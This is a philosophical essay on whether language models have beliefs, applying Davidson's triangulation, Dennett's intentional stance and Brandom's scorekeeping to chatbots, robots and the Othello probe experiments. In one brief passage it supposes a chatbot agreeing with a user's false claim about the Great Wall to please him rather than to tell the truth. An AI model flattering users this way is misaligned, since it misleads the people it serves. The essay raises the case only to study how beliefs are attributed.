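Davidson said in 1990 that he was speaking only of the computers he knew about. What follows applies his requirements to later systems, and he might not have agreed with the results.

A model trained only on text can produce sentences saying that dogs bark, that puppies grow into dogs, and that a dog is not a kind of cat. But letting an interpreter see the computer it runs on would give no further evidence about whether it thinks, because a dog could walk past the computer without changing the model's words.

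People also learn words from text, and someone who has only read about okapis can have beliefs about them. Davidson can accept this, because he requires causal contact with what we think about only "in the most basic cases". The reader has seen stripes, legs and forests, and her book describes okapis in terms of these. A text-only model learned "stripe", "leg" and "forest" from text too, so none of these words is a basic case from which it could learn the others.

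A text-only model may begin to meet Davidson's standard with words about writing. If an interpreter types a sentence and asks whether there is a comma in it, he and the model are both responding to the same comma, and the model received many commas in training. It also exchanges messages with people, and Davidson counts correspondence as a way of knowing someone. By his standard, then, the model has a better claim to mean comma by "comma" than to mean dog by "dog". This probably isn't enough for it to have beliefs about commas, because holism would require it to have many other beliefs about writing. For instance, it would need to understand that people write to tell each other about things, most of which the model has never encountered.

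Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), applies Davidson's objection to ChatGPT and similar models. Because these models learn only from language, they lack the experience of the world that using language requires. Akoğlan argues that we could not detect their thinking until people and machines share a world in which we can observe both, but does not conclude that they can't think. A robot that can sense and move might meet this condition, as might a model that works with images as well as words.

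A model that accepts images is trained on photographs paired with words that people have written about them. Light from real dogs produced the photographs of dogs, so dogs have affected the model's use of "dog" without an author having to describe them first. As in the story about cogs, if all these photographs had been of cogs, the model would respond to pictures just as it does now, but by Davidson's reasoning its word "dog" would apply to cogs.

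It is less clear whether the word applies to dogs or to pictures of dogs. The dog, the photograph and the numbers that encode it all help cause the model's response. Triangulation is supposed to settle such questions, as Ludwig notes, but when an interpreter looks at the same photograph, both the photograph and the dog are causes she shares with the model. She could ask it which of the two needs feeding, though it might have learned the answer from text. There would be better evidence that the word applies to dogs if the model could recognise the same dog in two photographs taken from different sides and use both to work out something that neither shows alone, because the photographs have the dog in common.

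This training also includes something like Davidson's second person, since someone looked at a photograph and labeled it "dog", and the model adjusts to both the photograph and the label. But in triangulation each creature reacts to the other, and that person was not reacting to the model.

Suppose, finally, that a family's robot has a camera and tells them when their dog is at the gate. One evening it says the dog is there, but the animal is a fox. The daughter looks out and says, "That's a fox." The robot looks again, and from then on it tells foxes from dogs. An interpreter can watch the animal, the girl and the robot together, and the robot is acquiring a history with dogs. This case comes closest to what Davidson asks for. He says that an artefact must be able to learn from causal interactions with the world and must already have done so, so it would not be enough for the robot to recognise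 dogs perfectly from the day it left the factory.

An agent that works only on a computer deals with files and web pages, not dogs. But if it reports that a file is missing, finds it in another folder and corrects its report, an interpreter can check its use of "file" much as Quine's linguist checked "Gavagai!". The same system may therefore meet the requirement for words like "file" but not for words like "dog".

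Quandt (2022), in *AI in society*, uses triangulation as a model for teams of people and machines. The central idea is "convergent cause", meaning that each partner responds to an object partly because of how the other is responding to it. The family's robot does this if it looks at the fox again because the girl has contradicted it, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner that steers round chair legs does not. Quandt says convergence comes in degrees, so a machine in a team can be more than a solitary responder without being an agent.

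Quandt proposes to measure a machine's progress by how people respond to it, and especially by whether they presume that it intends what it does. This is a sensible way to study teams, but it is weak evidence about the machine because, as Quandt also observes, people easily slip into saying that a vacuum cleaner is "looking" for dirt. The evidence would be stronger if people still presumed an intention after seeing the machine make mistakes and respond to correction.

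### Whether training is a history of the right kind

Davidson's imaginary programmer wrote the connections between words into the machine. Nobody wrote the connections for "dog" into a language model. The model learned to use the word by being adjusted to fit examples, which sounds more like learning than programming, and some philosophers think this connects its words to things.

Steffen Koch argues for this in the case of names. According to Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference, a girl who hears the name "Plato" in class can use it to refer to Plato even if she knows almost nothing about him, because a chain of speakers links her use of the name to him. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green reports Koch's conclusion that when a model uses a name, or seems to, the name refers to whatever it normally refers to in the language the model took it from. Koch suggests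 ways to extend this to words for kinds, which would include "dog". Green thinks the strategy is needlessly controversial.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that these chains extend to what a model produces. It holds that the output can still be meaningful and true, but that its reference derives from the intentions behind the model's design. Similarly, "Platform 4" on a station departure board can be true or false because the railway uses the board to inform passengers, even though the board itself doesn't mean anything by it. If models are like this, they are in the position Davidson described, in which someone else has supplied the meaning.

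Quandt objects to treating a machine's output as a message from its programmer, because the programmer is no better placed than anyone else to interpret what the machine does. This is true of language models, which often surprise the people who made them. But for the output to count as their message, the designers may only need a general intention that the model's words have their usual English meanings. Similarly, the announcements on a railway's station boards are messages from the railway, even though it doesn't plan each one.

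Both accounts are about what a model's words refer to. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends treating this question separately, using theories of linguistic content instead of theories of mental content. Davidson could not separate language from mental states so neatly, because his interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. Even if Koch is right that "dog" in a model's output refers to dogs, Davidson's interpreter would still want to know which sentences about dogs the model holds true. That is not obvious from its output, since it will also write that dogs can fly if someone asks for a fairy tale.

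Davidson's remarks about computers suggest a strict answer for text-only models. He grants that knowledge of dogs played a role in the computer's history, but he denies that this makes it the computer's knowledge. Similarly, only the people who wrote the training text have met dogs. Yet he also accepts that people learn a great deal through other people's words, and he never says how much of a thinker's knowledge could come this way. The answer depends entirely on his claim that some basic words must be connected more directly with things.

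### Kuczynski's objection

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees with Davidson that behaving like a thinker does not make something a thinker, but argues that Davidson gave a bad reason for this. He imagines Robo-John, which behaves exactly like a man called John. He supposes that a sandstorm assembled Robo-John by chance, so that it can't have got any knowledge of Plato from its builders. Robo-John then can't mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing connects it with him. According to Kuczynski, this shows that Robo-John can't have some thoughts, but not that it has none.

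He compares it with a brain in a vat that receives the same signals as an ordinary brain but has never been in contact with the things around us. Such a brain can't think about Socrates or water, but Kuczynski believes that it can think that a four-legged creature is moving about, and that it can do mathematics as well as we can. If you discovered that you were such a brain, you would conclude that your idea of Plato had been empty, but you would keep your idea of a leg, because understanding what a leg is only requires knowing what legs do. Kuczynski also holds that a vat brain just like Einstein's would be intelligent. If a follower of Davidson insists that it can't grasp any propositions, he answers that intelligence must consist in something other than seeing how propositions bear on one another.

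A Davidsonian can reply that legs support and move animals, so anyone who understands "leg" in this way must already understand "support", "move" and "animal". If none of these ideas has ever been connected with things, it is unclear what makes them ideas of legs and animals. Similarly, the dots and lines on a map without labels might show towns and roads, or lakes and rivers, and adding more of them will not necessarily settle which. This reply doesn't require contact with everything we think about, since we can think about unicorns because we have met horses and horns.

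The brain in a vat is also a misleading comparison for machines. It is natural to say that the brain thinks because we picture it having experiences like ours, but we are not entitled to assume that a language model has such experiences.

The reply is less convincing about mathematics. Nobody has causal contact with the number seven, and if a text-only model found a correct proof that there is no largest prime, the steps would be connected as they are for someone who understands the proof. A Davidsonian might say that children learn what numbers are by counting things, but a text-only model can be asked to count the words in a sentence, which it does have contact with.

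The force of the objection depends on which of Davidson's claims we consider. In "Turing's Test" he says there is no reason to think that the computer means anything. Kuczynski's argument doesn't challenge this claim, since it gives no evidence that any particular machine has thoughts. But in "Representation and Interpretation" Davidson says that an artefact cannot have thoughts unless it has learned from causal interactions with the world. This requires the premise that a creature without the basic thoughts has no thoughts at all, which he draws from the same views about holism and triangulation that he used to argue that the dog has no thoughts. Anyone who found those arguments unconvincing about the dog has no better reason to accept them about a text-only model, but anyone who accepted them will have to take seriously the possibility that the family's robot has thoughts.

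## Attributing beliefs without requiring language

Davidson requires a thinker to have both a language and a history. Dennett, whom philosophers also cite for interpretationism, requires neither. He asks whether we can reliably predict what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A dog, which has no language, can pass this test, and so can a machine with no past.

### Explaining behaviour well

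For an interpretationist, whether a system has attitudes depends on whether attributing them explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald say that explaining it well means, roughly, that the hypothesis that the system has attitudes and is rational must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predict accurately enough in a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

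Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining the fall by gravity, but it gives worse predictions, since an apple with that desire should also roll itself off a table. When a woman buys a cup of coffee, a biologist could in principle explain her behavior cell by cell, but it is far simpler, and almost as accurate, to say that she wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. On this definition, the woman has beliefs and desires and the apple does not.

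Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, retells Dennett's example of a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design is far too complicated in practice. It is much easier to treat the computer as an opponent that wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

The definition does not require language. If we suppose that Malcolm's dog wants the cat and believes it is up the oak, we can predict that he will go on barking there and will leave when he sees the cat in the maple. If no simpler account of the dog predicts as much, he has the belief, and we don't need to ask whether he has the concept of belief. The definition doesn't require a past either, so Swampman would have beliefs from his first minute, because Davidson's friends could predict his behavior as well as they had predicted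 Davidson's.

A system's surroundings and past can still affect which beliefs it has. Byrne allows Dennett's interpreter to know anything that ordinary people would treat as evidence, including whether the liquid in your glass is water or only looks like water. So the interpreter could agree with Davidson that the man who grew up among cogs has beliefs about cogs, not dogs. But she would not agree that someone with no past has no beliefs at all.

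### True attributions and convenient ones

A forecaster who says that a storm wants to move north is using a convenient way of talking that nobody takes literally. Byrne finds hints in Dennett's 1971 paper "Intentional Systems" that all talk of beliefs and desires might be like this, including our talk about one another. By 1979, Dennett was claiming that being predictable by attributing beliefs and desires is "all there is to being a true believer". On the first view, it is useful but strictly false to say that a chess computer wants to win, while on the second it is true if the attribution belongs to the best interpretation of the computer.

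Byrne states the second view in terms of an ideal interpreter, an idealised human being who never loses concentration or makes a mistake about the physical facts. On this view, someone believes something if and only if such an interpreter, with the right information, would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. Interpretationists take this to follow from what belief is, not from any discovery about people. The interpreter must not know in advance what the person believes, or the claim would be trivial. The view doesn't make belief a matter of opinion, since an ordinary observer who disagrees with the ideal interpreter is wrong.

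Dennett's interpreter uses our everyday methods of interpreting friends and neighbours, but uses them better, while Davidson's starts from scratch, like a scientist in an unfamiliar country. Byrne thinks neither interpreter is adequate. In one of his examples, you are walking through a forest, lost in thought, and notice a rabbit in the long grass. You give no sign of having seen it, and by the end of the walk you have forgotten it. You certainly believed at the time that there was a rabbit ahead, since you would have said so if you had met a hunter on the path. But an interpreter who had watched your every movement could not have known this. She would need to know what you would have done in situations that never arose, and we cannot in general learn that by watching people.

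Lederman and Mahowald's definition handles the rabbit example better, because it counts what a system would do as well as what it does. A drawback is that some facts about what people believe may be impossible to discover. This is less of a problem with a language model. A researcher can stop a conversation, ask the question the hunter would have asked, then restore the conversation to the point before the question and ask something else. Nobody can do this with a person, so in this respect interpretationism is easier to apply to a chatbot than to the people it was meant for.

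### The argument from new names

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to argue against bibliotechnism, their name for a view associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik. The view is that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because the marks on the copy come from marks an author made. If bibliotechnism is right, any meaning in a model's words must come from what people have written in a similar way.

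They first defend this view against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. A simple program could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564" by swapping in another name at random. The new sentence is false but meaningful, since the program took both the name and the sentence structure from human writing. A language model takes much more from its training text, including whatever makes a string of words intelligible, so its new sentences can have borrowed meaning too.

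New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called Robespierre that before, so GPT-4 cannot have borrowed the name's reference from earlier uses. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and then uses the names to describe it, so the things named are new too. Lederman and Mahowald assume that models can do this and do not report a test.

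Perhaps the new name borrows its reference from someone's intentions instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- The people who rated the model's replies during training may have tied its words to the world. But they suspect that a model without this training could also do the task.
- The model's makers may have intended its words to have their usual meanings, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to give temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the name referred to Robespierre only in the first team's copy.
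- The user may intend the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a program that produced prompts at random might happen to produce this one, and the reply would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well.
- Readers may give the name its reference by understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the best of the four proposals, but they note that a reader can also understand letters that the wind has blown in the sand, which mean nothing.

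A bibliotechnist could also try extending the account of new sentences. Novelists, doctors and journalists often give people made-up names, and the training text contains many examples. A model might have learned this practice along with grammar, so that "Marion Starlight" gets its reference from the descriptions around it, whose words have their usual meanings. Lederman and Mahowald reply that each proposal of this kind makes bibliotechnism more complicated, while the rival explanation, that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, stays simple. That explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about her.

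The prediction needs testing, because the example doesn't fit it perfectly. GPT-4 also wrote that Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, the commoners of France. The best-known such pamphlet is by Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. GPT-4 may have intended Robespierre all along and been wrong about the pamphlet, or it may not have settled on anyone until the later clues ruled out everyone else. A researcher could find out by rerunning the reply many times from the sentence about the pamphlet. It would be reasonable to say that GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind when it wrote that sentence if Marion Starlight always went to the guillotine, but not if she sometimes lived to serve under Napoleon, as Sieyès did.

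Lederman and Mahowald claim only that if models do everything the two expect, we should become more confident that models have attitudes. They do not try to prove interpretationism, but they think it is reasonable to give it some credence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that interpretationism is true. If it is, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that models have attitudes, and if it isn't, a 10 per cent chance. Her overall estimate is then 26 per cent. If the new names lead her to raise the 50 per cent to 80 and change nothing else, her overall estimate rises to 38 per cent.

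But if she finds it absurd that a chatbot has intentions, she may take the example as a reason to doubt interpretationism. If her confidence in it fell from 40 per cent to 20, her overall figure would end at 24 per cent, slightly below where it began. So the argument works for people who don't change their view of interpretationism as they look at the evidence, but is weaker against those who judge theories of belief partly by what they imply about chatbots.

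### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever reach a stronger conclusion without relying on a theory of belief. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) argues directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. For example, one might argue that a chatbot that reliably answers when asked when the last train leaves knows when it leaves, and that anyone who knows something believes it. If the chatbot then suggests an earlier train, it presumably wants the traveller to get there on time.

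The direct argument depends on what "answers" means. A recorded message at the station also answers the question about the last train, but the recording doesn't know anything. Frankish, who denies that chatbots assert anything, could say that chatbots answer questions only in this loose sense. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a chatbot can also work out whether you will still catch the train if your meeting runs late, which no recording can do. This is a good reply, but it appeals to how much of the chatbot's behaviour we can explain by supposing that it knows the timetable, just as an interpretationist would. The direct argument may therefore be less independent of theories of belief than it looks.

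### Internal representations and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein draw on existing theories to test whether a language model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act. They include the second test because almost every theory explains beliefs and desires partly by what they lead people to do.

For the first test, they collect five conditions from rival theories of representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, help cause its behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection, as the parts of an animal's brain do. They argue that language models meet all five. Training, for instance, resembles natural selection because it keeps whatever reduces the model's errors.

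Their main example is a language model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. The model received no rules and no picture of a board, but it learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity alone whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up a pattern that the model never uses, so it matters that the researchers also intervened on the model's activity. As Chalmers describes it, when they changed the activity for a black piece into the activity for a white one, the model went on to make moves that suited the altered board.

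The evidence is mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the case for internal representations strong overall, but they mention other researchers who think the Othello model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about the second test. Agents that write software break a large goal into smaller ones, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to describe this by saying what they believe, want and intend. But users give these agents their goals, an agent may begin each session with no memory of the last, and training may give it tendencies that depend on how someone words a request. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious problem. They conclude that language models represent the world but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

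Some of these doubts are weaker than others. An employee whose manager sets her goals still wants to finish the report, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions starts each one with some information from the last. But this second test is the one that matters to interpretationists, because on their view a system's internal states are not directly relevant. The strong evidence about representations therefore counts most for people who reject interpretationism and think that beliefs are internal states of the right kind.

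### Interpreting what a system computes

An interpreter who looks only at a language model's behaviour ignores unusually plentiful evidence about its computation. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour, and Lewis's works from all the physical facts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers adds a third kind of interpreter, who starts from the facts about a system's computation, such as its structure, learned weights, current activity and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that nobody could collect all the physical facts about a person, but researchers can record almost all the facts about an AI system's computation.

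Chalmers would like researchers to use these facts to build what he calls a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, the judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The log has to distinguish attitudes as well as contents. If researchers find that a model is representing an earthquake, they also need to know whether it believes that an earthquake has happened or is trying to cause one.

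Present methods fall well short of this. Meng and colleagues (2022) found activity in a model's middle layers that seemed crucial to its placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris. They then edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. This looks like a change of belief, since the edit also changed the model's travel advice, which was now to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not complete it with the Eiffel Tower. A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could easily do so.

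An interpreter who looks inside a system still has to consider its behaviour, because she cannot decide whether some activity is a belief or a desire without knowing what it leads the system to do. Chalmers thinks that beliefs and desires are plausibly defined in part by a system's tendency to act in ways it believes will bring about what it desires. Looking inside therefore adds to the evidence from behaviour, and it is most useful when the behaviour fits more than one interpretation.

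### A thermostat, a lookup table and a tie

We can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder than that. If reliable prediction were enough for belief, the thermostat would have beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted something close to this in 1979. He thought it was legitimate to attribute beliefs to a machine when the attribution gave the same information about the machine as it would about a person, but useful only when it helped us understand or repair the machine. By these standards, attributing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful.

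The thermostat does not qualify under Lederman and Mahowald's definition, which requires the attribution to be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold is no simpler than saying that a strip of metal bends and closes a switch. Chalmers suggests a compromise, on which the thermostat has representations and goals in a broad sense that does not require a mind. Neither view settles exactly which systems have beliefs. We would have more reason to attribute beliefs to a heating system that learned when the family came home and that opened the blinds on sunny days to save fuel. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about robot vacuum cleaners, which meet some of their conditions to a small degree.

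The lookup table is a more serious problem. Imagine a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation anyone could have with it in an hour. It finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the reply next to it. Its answers are as good as a person's, so attributing beliefs to it would predict what it says. The attribution would also be far simpler than the list. A message of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can take 10<sup>60</sup> forms, and even if only one in a billion of these made sense, there would be more opening messages than atoms in the Earth. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour therefore has to say that the table has beliefs, although it only looks up replies in a list.

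Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, which Byrne discusses. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain, using a vast table of what a typical person with a given history would do in each situation. Peacocke says that the body has no attitudes and is just a puppet. Byrne finds this debatable. He thinks the Martians in the story are misleading, and suggests imagining a computer small enough to fit inside the body's skull. He adds that an interpretationist can let facts about a system's insides count against attributing beliefs to it. She can then deny that the table has beliefs, but she has to admit that behaving like a believer is not enough to be one.

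Either answer leaves language models in a better position than the table. No machine could store so many conversations, so a model that does well in conversations nobody anticipated must be doing something else. Li and colleagues left one of the four possible openings out of the Othello model's training games, and the model played just as well after that opening. Goldstein and Levinstein also describe a model that learned a kind of addition. It first memorised the training sums and failed on new ones. With much more training, it learned a general method, did well on new sums and lost what it had memorised.

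Two attributions can also predict behaviour equally well. In an example of Byrne's, a man looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe that the cup is there, but he may think it is an illusion and not want the people who set it up to know that he has seen through it. Similarly, if a chatbot agrees with a user who says he has heard that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the chatbot may believe this and want to tell the truth, or believe the opposite and want to please him.

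Usually we can separate such pairs by changing the situation. If the chatbot says that the wall is not visible when the user has not given his own view, the second attribution looks better. But we can imagine two attributions that would agree in every possible situation. Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson both accept that what a person believes is sometimes indeterminate, and an interpretationist can say the same about a chatbot. Some ties of this kind are harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is harder to accept that there may be no fact about whether a chatbot is honest or flattering us. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal states can hope to settle the question by looking inside the chatbot. An interpretationist can also use evidence from inside, but only as a guide to what the chatbot would do in untried situations.

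### Whether interpretationism attributes too much

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes minds to things that do not have them. It lets us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knew how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to look for dust. He argues that these descriptions fit the behaviour but not what is going on in the machine. Deep Blue may have been processing data about positions rather than pondering its moves. Words such as "believe" and "want" refer to states of minds and brains, so applying them to machines suggests that machines have the same kinds of states as living things.

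Some of the examples are stronger than others. A cheap vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits something is like the thermostat, since we can explain everything it does without mentioning a desire for dust. Deep Blue is different, because no one could have predicted its moves in practice from its circuits. Deep Blue was processing data, but that does not rule out that it was also choosing moves in order to win, just as a grandmaster's firing neurons do not rule out that she is thinking.

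DeVita claims that "believe" refers to states of brains. That would settle the matter if true, but interpretationists deny it. He also says philosophers still disagree about what beliefs and desires are, and he takes this as a reason not to use the words for machines. The disagreement is at least as good a reason not to be sure that machines lack beliefs and desires.

His better argument is that our ability to read minds probably evolved for understanding creatures with brains like ours, and may misfire when a chatbot triggers it. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that their definition requires the attribution of beliefs to predict what the system does, so our inclination to attribute them is not enough. The argument is more troubling for the version of Dennett's view that Byrne describes, in which the ideal interpreter uses our everyday methods. If those methods are unsuited to machines, even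 someone who applies them perfectly will get machines wrong.

DeVita also discusses a proposal from another 2025 paper by Chalmers, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Chalmers suggests that when we can interpret a system's behaviour as showing a belief, we should say it has a quasi-belief and leave open whether the belief is real. We could then predict and explain what chatbots do without claiming that they have minds. DeVita finds such explanations hollow, because they borrow psychological terms and may miss whatever is distinctive about the machine. This seems too harsh, since a quasi-belief that the shop closes at six explains why a chatbot plans a trip for five. But the proposal puts off the question of whether chatbots have beliefs, and an interpretationist will ask what a real belief has that a quasi-belief lacks.

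DeVita would prefer to describe language models without psychological words. He replaces knowledge with a "K-state", in which a system takes a question, consults its stored information and produces a correct answer. A "B-state" is similar but adds a degree of certainty, and a "D-state", which replaces desire, ranks the possible answers by how well they serve some goal. These terms may be useful for describing how a system handles a question, but it is hard to see how they avoid psychology, because he would have to explain what makes a goal the system's own. If he says that the system's goal is whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, given its information, his account is very close to the interpretationist's account of desire.

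## Brandom: belief as a commitment others can hold you to

A parrot can learn to squawk "Raawk, that's red" whenever it sees something red. A woman who says "That's red" of the same things may be no more reliable. As Wanderer notes in *Parrots*, Brandom has several times introduced his view of mind and language by asking how the two differ. He answers that the woman, unlike the parrot, knows what follows from her claim and what it rules out. If she says that an apple is red, she can conclude that it is coloured and probably ripe, and she won't say that it is green all over.

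### Labels and descriptions

Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, bases this answer on a distinction that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew between labelling and describing. If you find a red, yellow or green sticker on every box in an attic, you can tell from the stickers only which boxes belong together. Once you learn that red means "throw away", green means "keep" and yellow means "decide later", you can read each sticker as a description, because you know what follows from it. A reliable response on its own only labels things. For example, iron rusts in some places and not in others, which sorts places into two kinds but doesn't describe them.

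Brandom calls the parrot sentient and the woman both sentient and sapient. Sentience is awareness in the sense of being awake, and anything that can feel pain has it. Sapience is having states with content, such as beliefs, desires and intentions.

Brandom accepts that animals deal skilfully with the world. A predator stalking its prey has what he calls practical intentionality, meaning that its behaviour is directed at something. Discursive intentionality belongs to those who can make claims about things, and Brandom's version of the language criterion is that nobody has it without taking part in a language. Like Davidson, he thinks that neither thought nor language comes first, but he connects them through responsibility, whereas Davidson used the idea of error.

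### How to keep score

Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score on one another. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) explains that, in the simplest case, a player's score is a list of the claims she is committed to, with the ones she is also entitled to marked. A guest who says that the last bus leaves at ten is committed to that claim even if she made it up, but she is entitled to it only if she has a good reason, such as having read the timetable.

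A scorekeeper also needs to know how claims bear on one another. Brandom describes three relations:

- An inference preserves commitment if anyone committed to the premise counts as committed to the conclusion. Someone who says that a sample is pure copper is committed to its conducting electricity.
- An inference preserves entitlement if anyone entitled to the premise counts as entitled to the conclusion, unless something else tells against it. Someone entitled to say that the barometer is falling is normally entitled to say that a storm is coming.
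- Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Nobody is entitled to say of one figure both that it is square and that it is circular.

A speaker can still be committed to two incompatible claims, just as someone can promise to be in two places at once, but she is then entitled to neither claim.

When a speaker asserts something, her hearers add the claim and its consequences to her score. They may also repeat the claim on her authority and refer anyone who asks for reasons back to her. She is normally entitled to the claim by default, but loses that entitlement if someone challenges it appropriately. She can regain it by giving a reason or by deferring to someone else who has one. If she withdraws the claim, her hearers remove it from her score, along with anything she was committed to only because of it. She may then regain entitlement to other claims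 that the withdrawn claim had blocked.

Suppose Nora and Sam are looking at a British penny. Sam knows that magnets don't pick up copper, but Nora has never heard this. The table shows the scores after each move, counting only claims about the penny. "Magnetic" means a magnet picks it up, and a tick means the scorekeeper considers the speaker entitled to the claim.

| Move | Nora's score in her own book | Nora's score in Sam's book | Sam's score in both books |
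|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nora says that the penny is copper | copper ✓ | copper ✓, not magnetic ✓ | none |
| 2. Sam asks how she knows | copper | copper, not magnetic | none |
| 3. Nora answers that it is copper-coloured | copper-coloured ✓, copper ✓ | copper-coloured ✓, copper ✓, not magnetic ✓ | none |
| 4. Nora tries a magnet and says that the penny is magnetic | copper-coloured ✓, copper ✓, magnetic ✓ | copper-coloured ✓, copper, not magnetic, magnetic, not copper | none |
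| 5. Sam says that it is magnetic and so isn't copper, and Nora takes his word that copper is never magnetic | copper-coloured ✓, copper, not magnetic, magnetic, not copper | copper-coloured ✓, copper, not magnetic, magnetic, not copper | magnetic ✓, not copper ✓ |
| 6. Nora withdraws her claim that it is copper | copper-coloured ✓, magnetic ✓, not copper ✓ | copper-coloured ✓, magnetic ✓, not copper ✓ | magnetic ✓, not copper ✓ |

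The two books differ from the first move, because Sam takes Nora to be committed to something that she doesn't know follows from her claim. The difference begins to matter at the fourth move. Nora thinks that she has simply learned another fact about the penny, while Sam thinks that she has contradicted herself. (British pennies made since 1992 are steel with a thin coat of copper.)

Sam does not even count Nora as entitled to say that the penny is magnetic, although she has just watched the magnet pick it up. The incompatibility shows that she has to give up one of her claims, but not which one. MacFarlane makes a similar point, which he credits to Gilbert Harman. Someone who learns that one of her beliefs has a certain consequence may do better to drop the belief than to accept the consequence.

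### Commitments a speaker does not know about

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Brandom says that when he claims a coin is copper, he commits himself to its melting at 1085°C, "whether I know it or not". A tenant who signs a lease is similarly bound by clauses she didn't read. A speaker's commitments depend on the shared, public meaning of her words, not only on what she has in mind.

Brandom credits Kant with the underlying idea that people are responsible for their judgements and actions in a way that other animals are not responsible for their responses. In Brandom's view, the ability to bind themselves by rules sets thinkers apart, rather than the special kind of substance that Descartes proposed. Nora needs a brain to talk and reason, but no one could find her commitment by searching her brain. Brandom treats intentions similarly, as commitments about what shall be so.

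It sounds wrong to say that Nora believed from the start that the penny wasn't magnetic, because she would have been willing to collect spilled pennies with a magnet. We need to know which commitments she acknowledges, in speech or action, to predict what she will do, and we also need to know what else she has committed herself to if we want to tell whether she is right. The ordinary word "belief" fits the commitments she acknowledges better than the rest.

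Brandom allows us to attribute beliefs that someone would not admit to, if these make the best sense of what she does. A man may sincerely say that he trusts his brother but count the spoons after each of his brother's visits. His words and actions are evidence for two incompatible beliefs, and a scorekeeper can record both without deciding which of them is really in the man's head.

### Original and derivative intentionality

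The stickers in the attic mean something only because the owner gave them a meaning. Philosophers call this derivative intentionality. Something has original intentionality if its content does not come from an outside user or interpreter. For Brandom, words get their content in the first place from speakers' practice of keeping score on one another.

Keeping score takes more than predicting what people will say. As Reinikainen explains, someone who attributes a commitment treats the speaker as obliged to uphold the claim if its truth or her right to make it is questioned. A dog who hears Nora say "walk" may expect her to fetch the lead, and whine if she sits down again. But to attribute a commitment to her, he would have to treat her as obliged either to make good on what she said or to take it back. Brandom thinks only those who take part in the practice can do this.

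This gives him an answer to a question that interpretationism raises. If Nora has beliefs because an interpreter can attribute them to her, the interpreter presumably has beliefs too, so what gives those their content? Brandom's interpreters are members of the same community, each keeping score on the others. This mutual dependence need not be circular, because some things can only start together, as when two people who have never shaken hands before shake hands with each other.

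### Being treated as a speaker

In medieval France, courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children. The judges treated the pigs as answerable for what they had done, but no pig could give an excuse or ask what the charge was. So being answerable takes more than being treated that way by others.

Brandom thinks that commitments exist only because people treat one another as committed, but he avoids this result because he follows Hegel in requiring the recognition to be reciprocal. The pigs did not treat the judges as bound by anything. Similarly, an owner who takes his parrot's word that the traffic light is red may be using the parrot as a good detector, but trusting it doesn't make it a speaker. The parrot would also have to respond to reasons and keep track of what its owner and others had committed themselves to.

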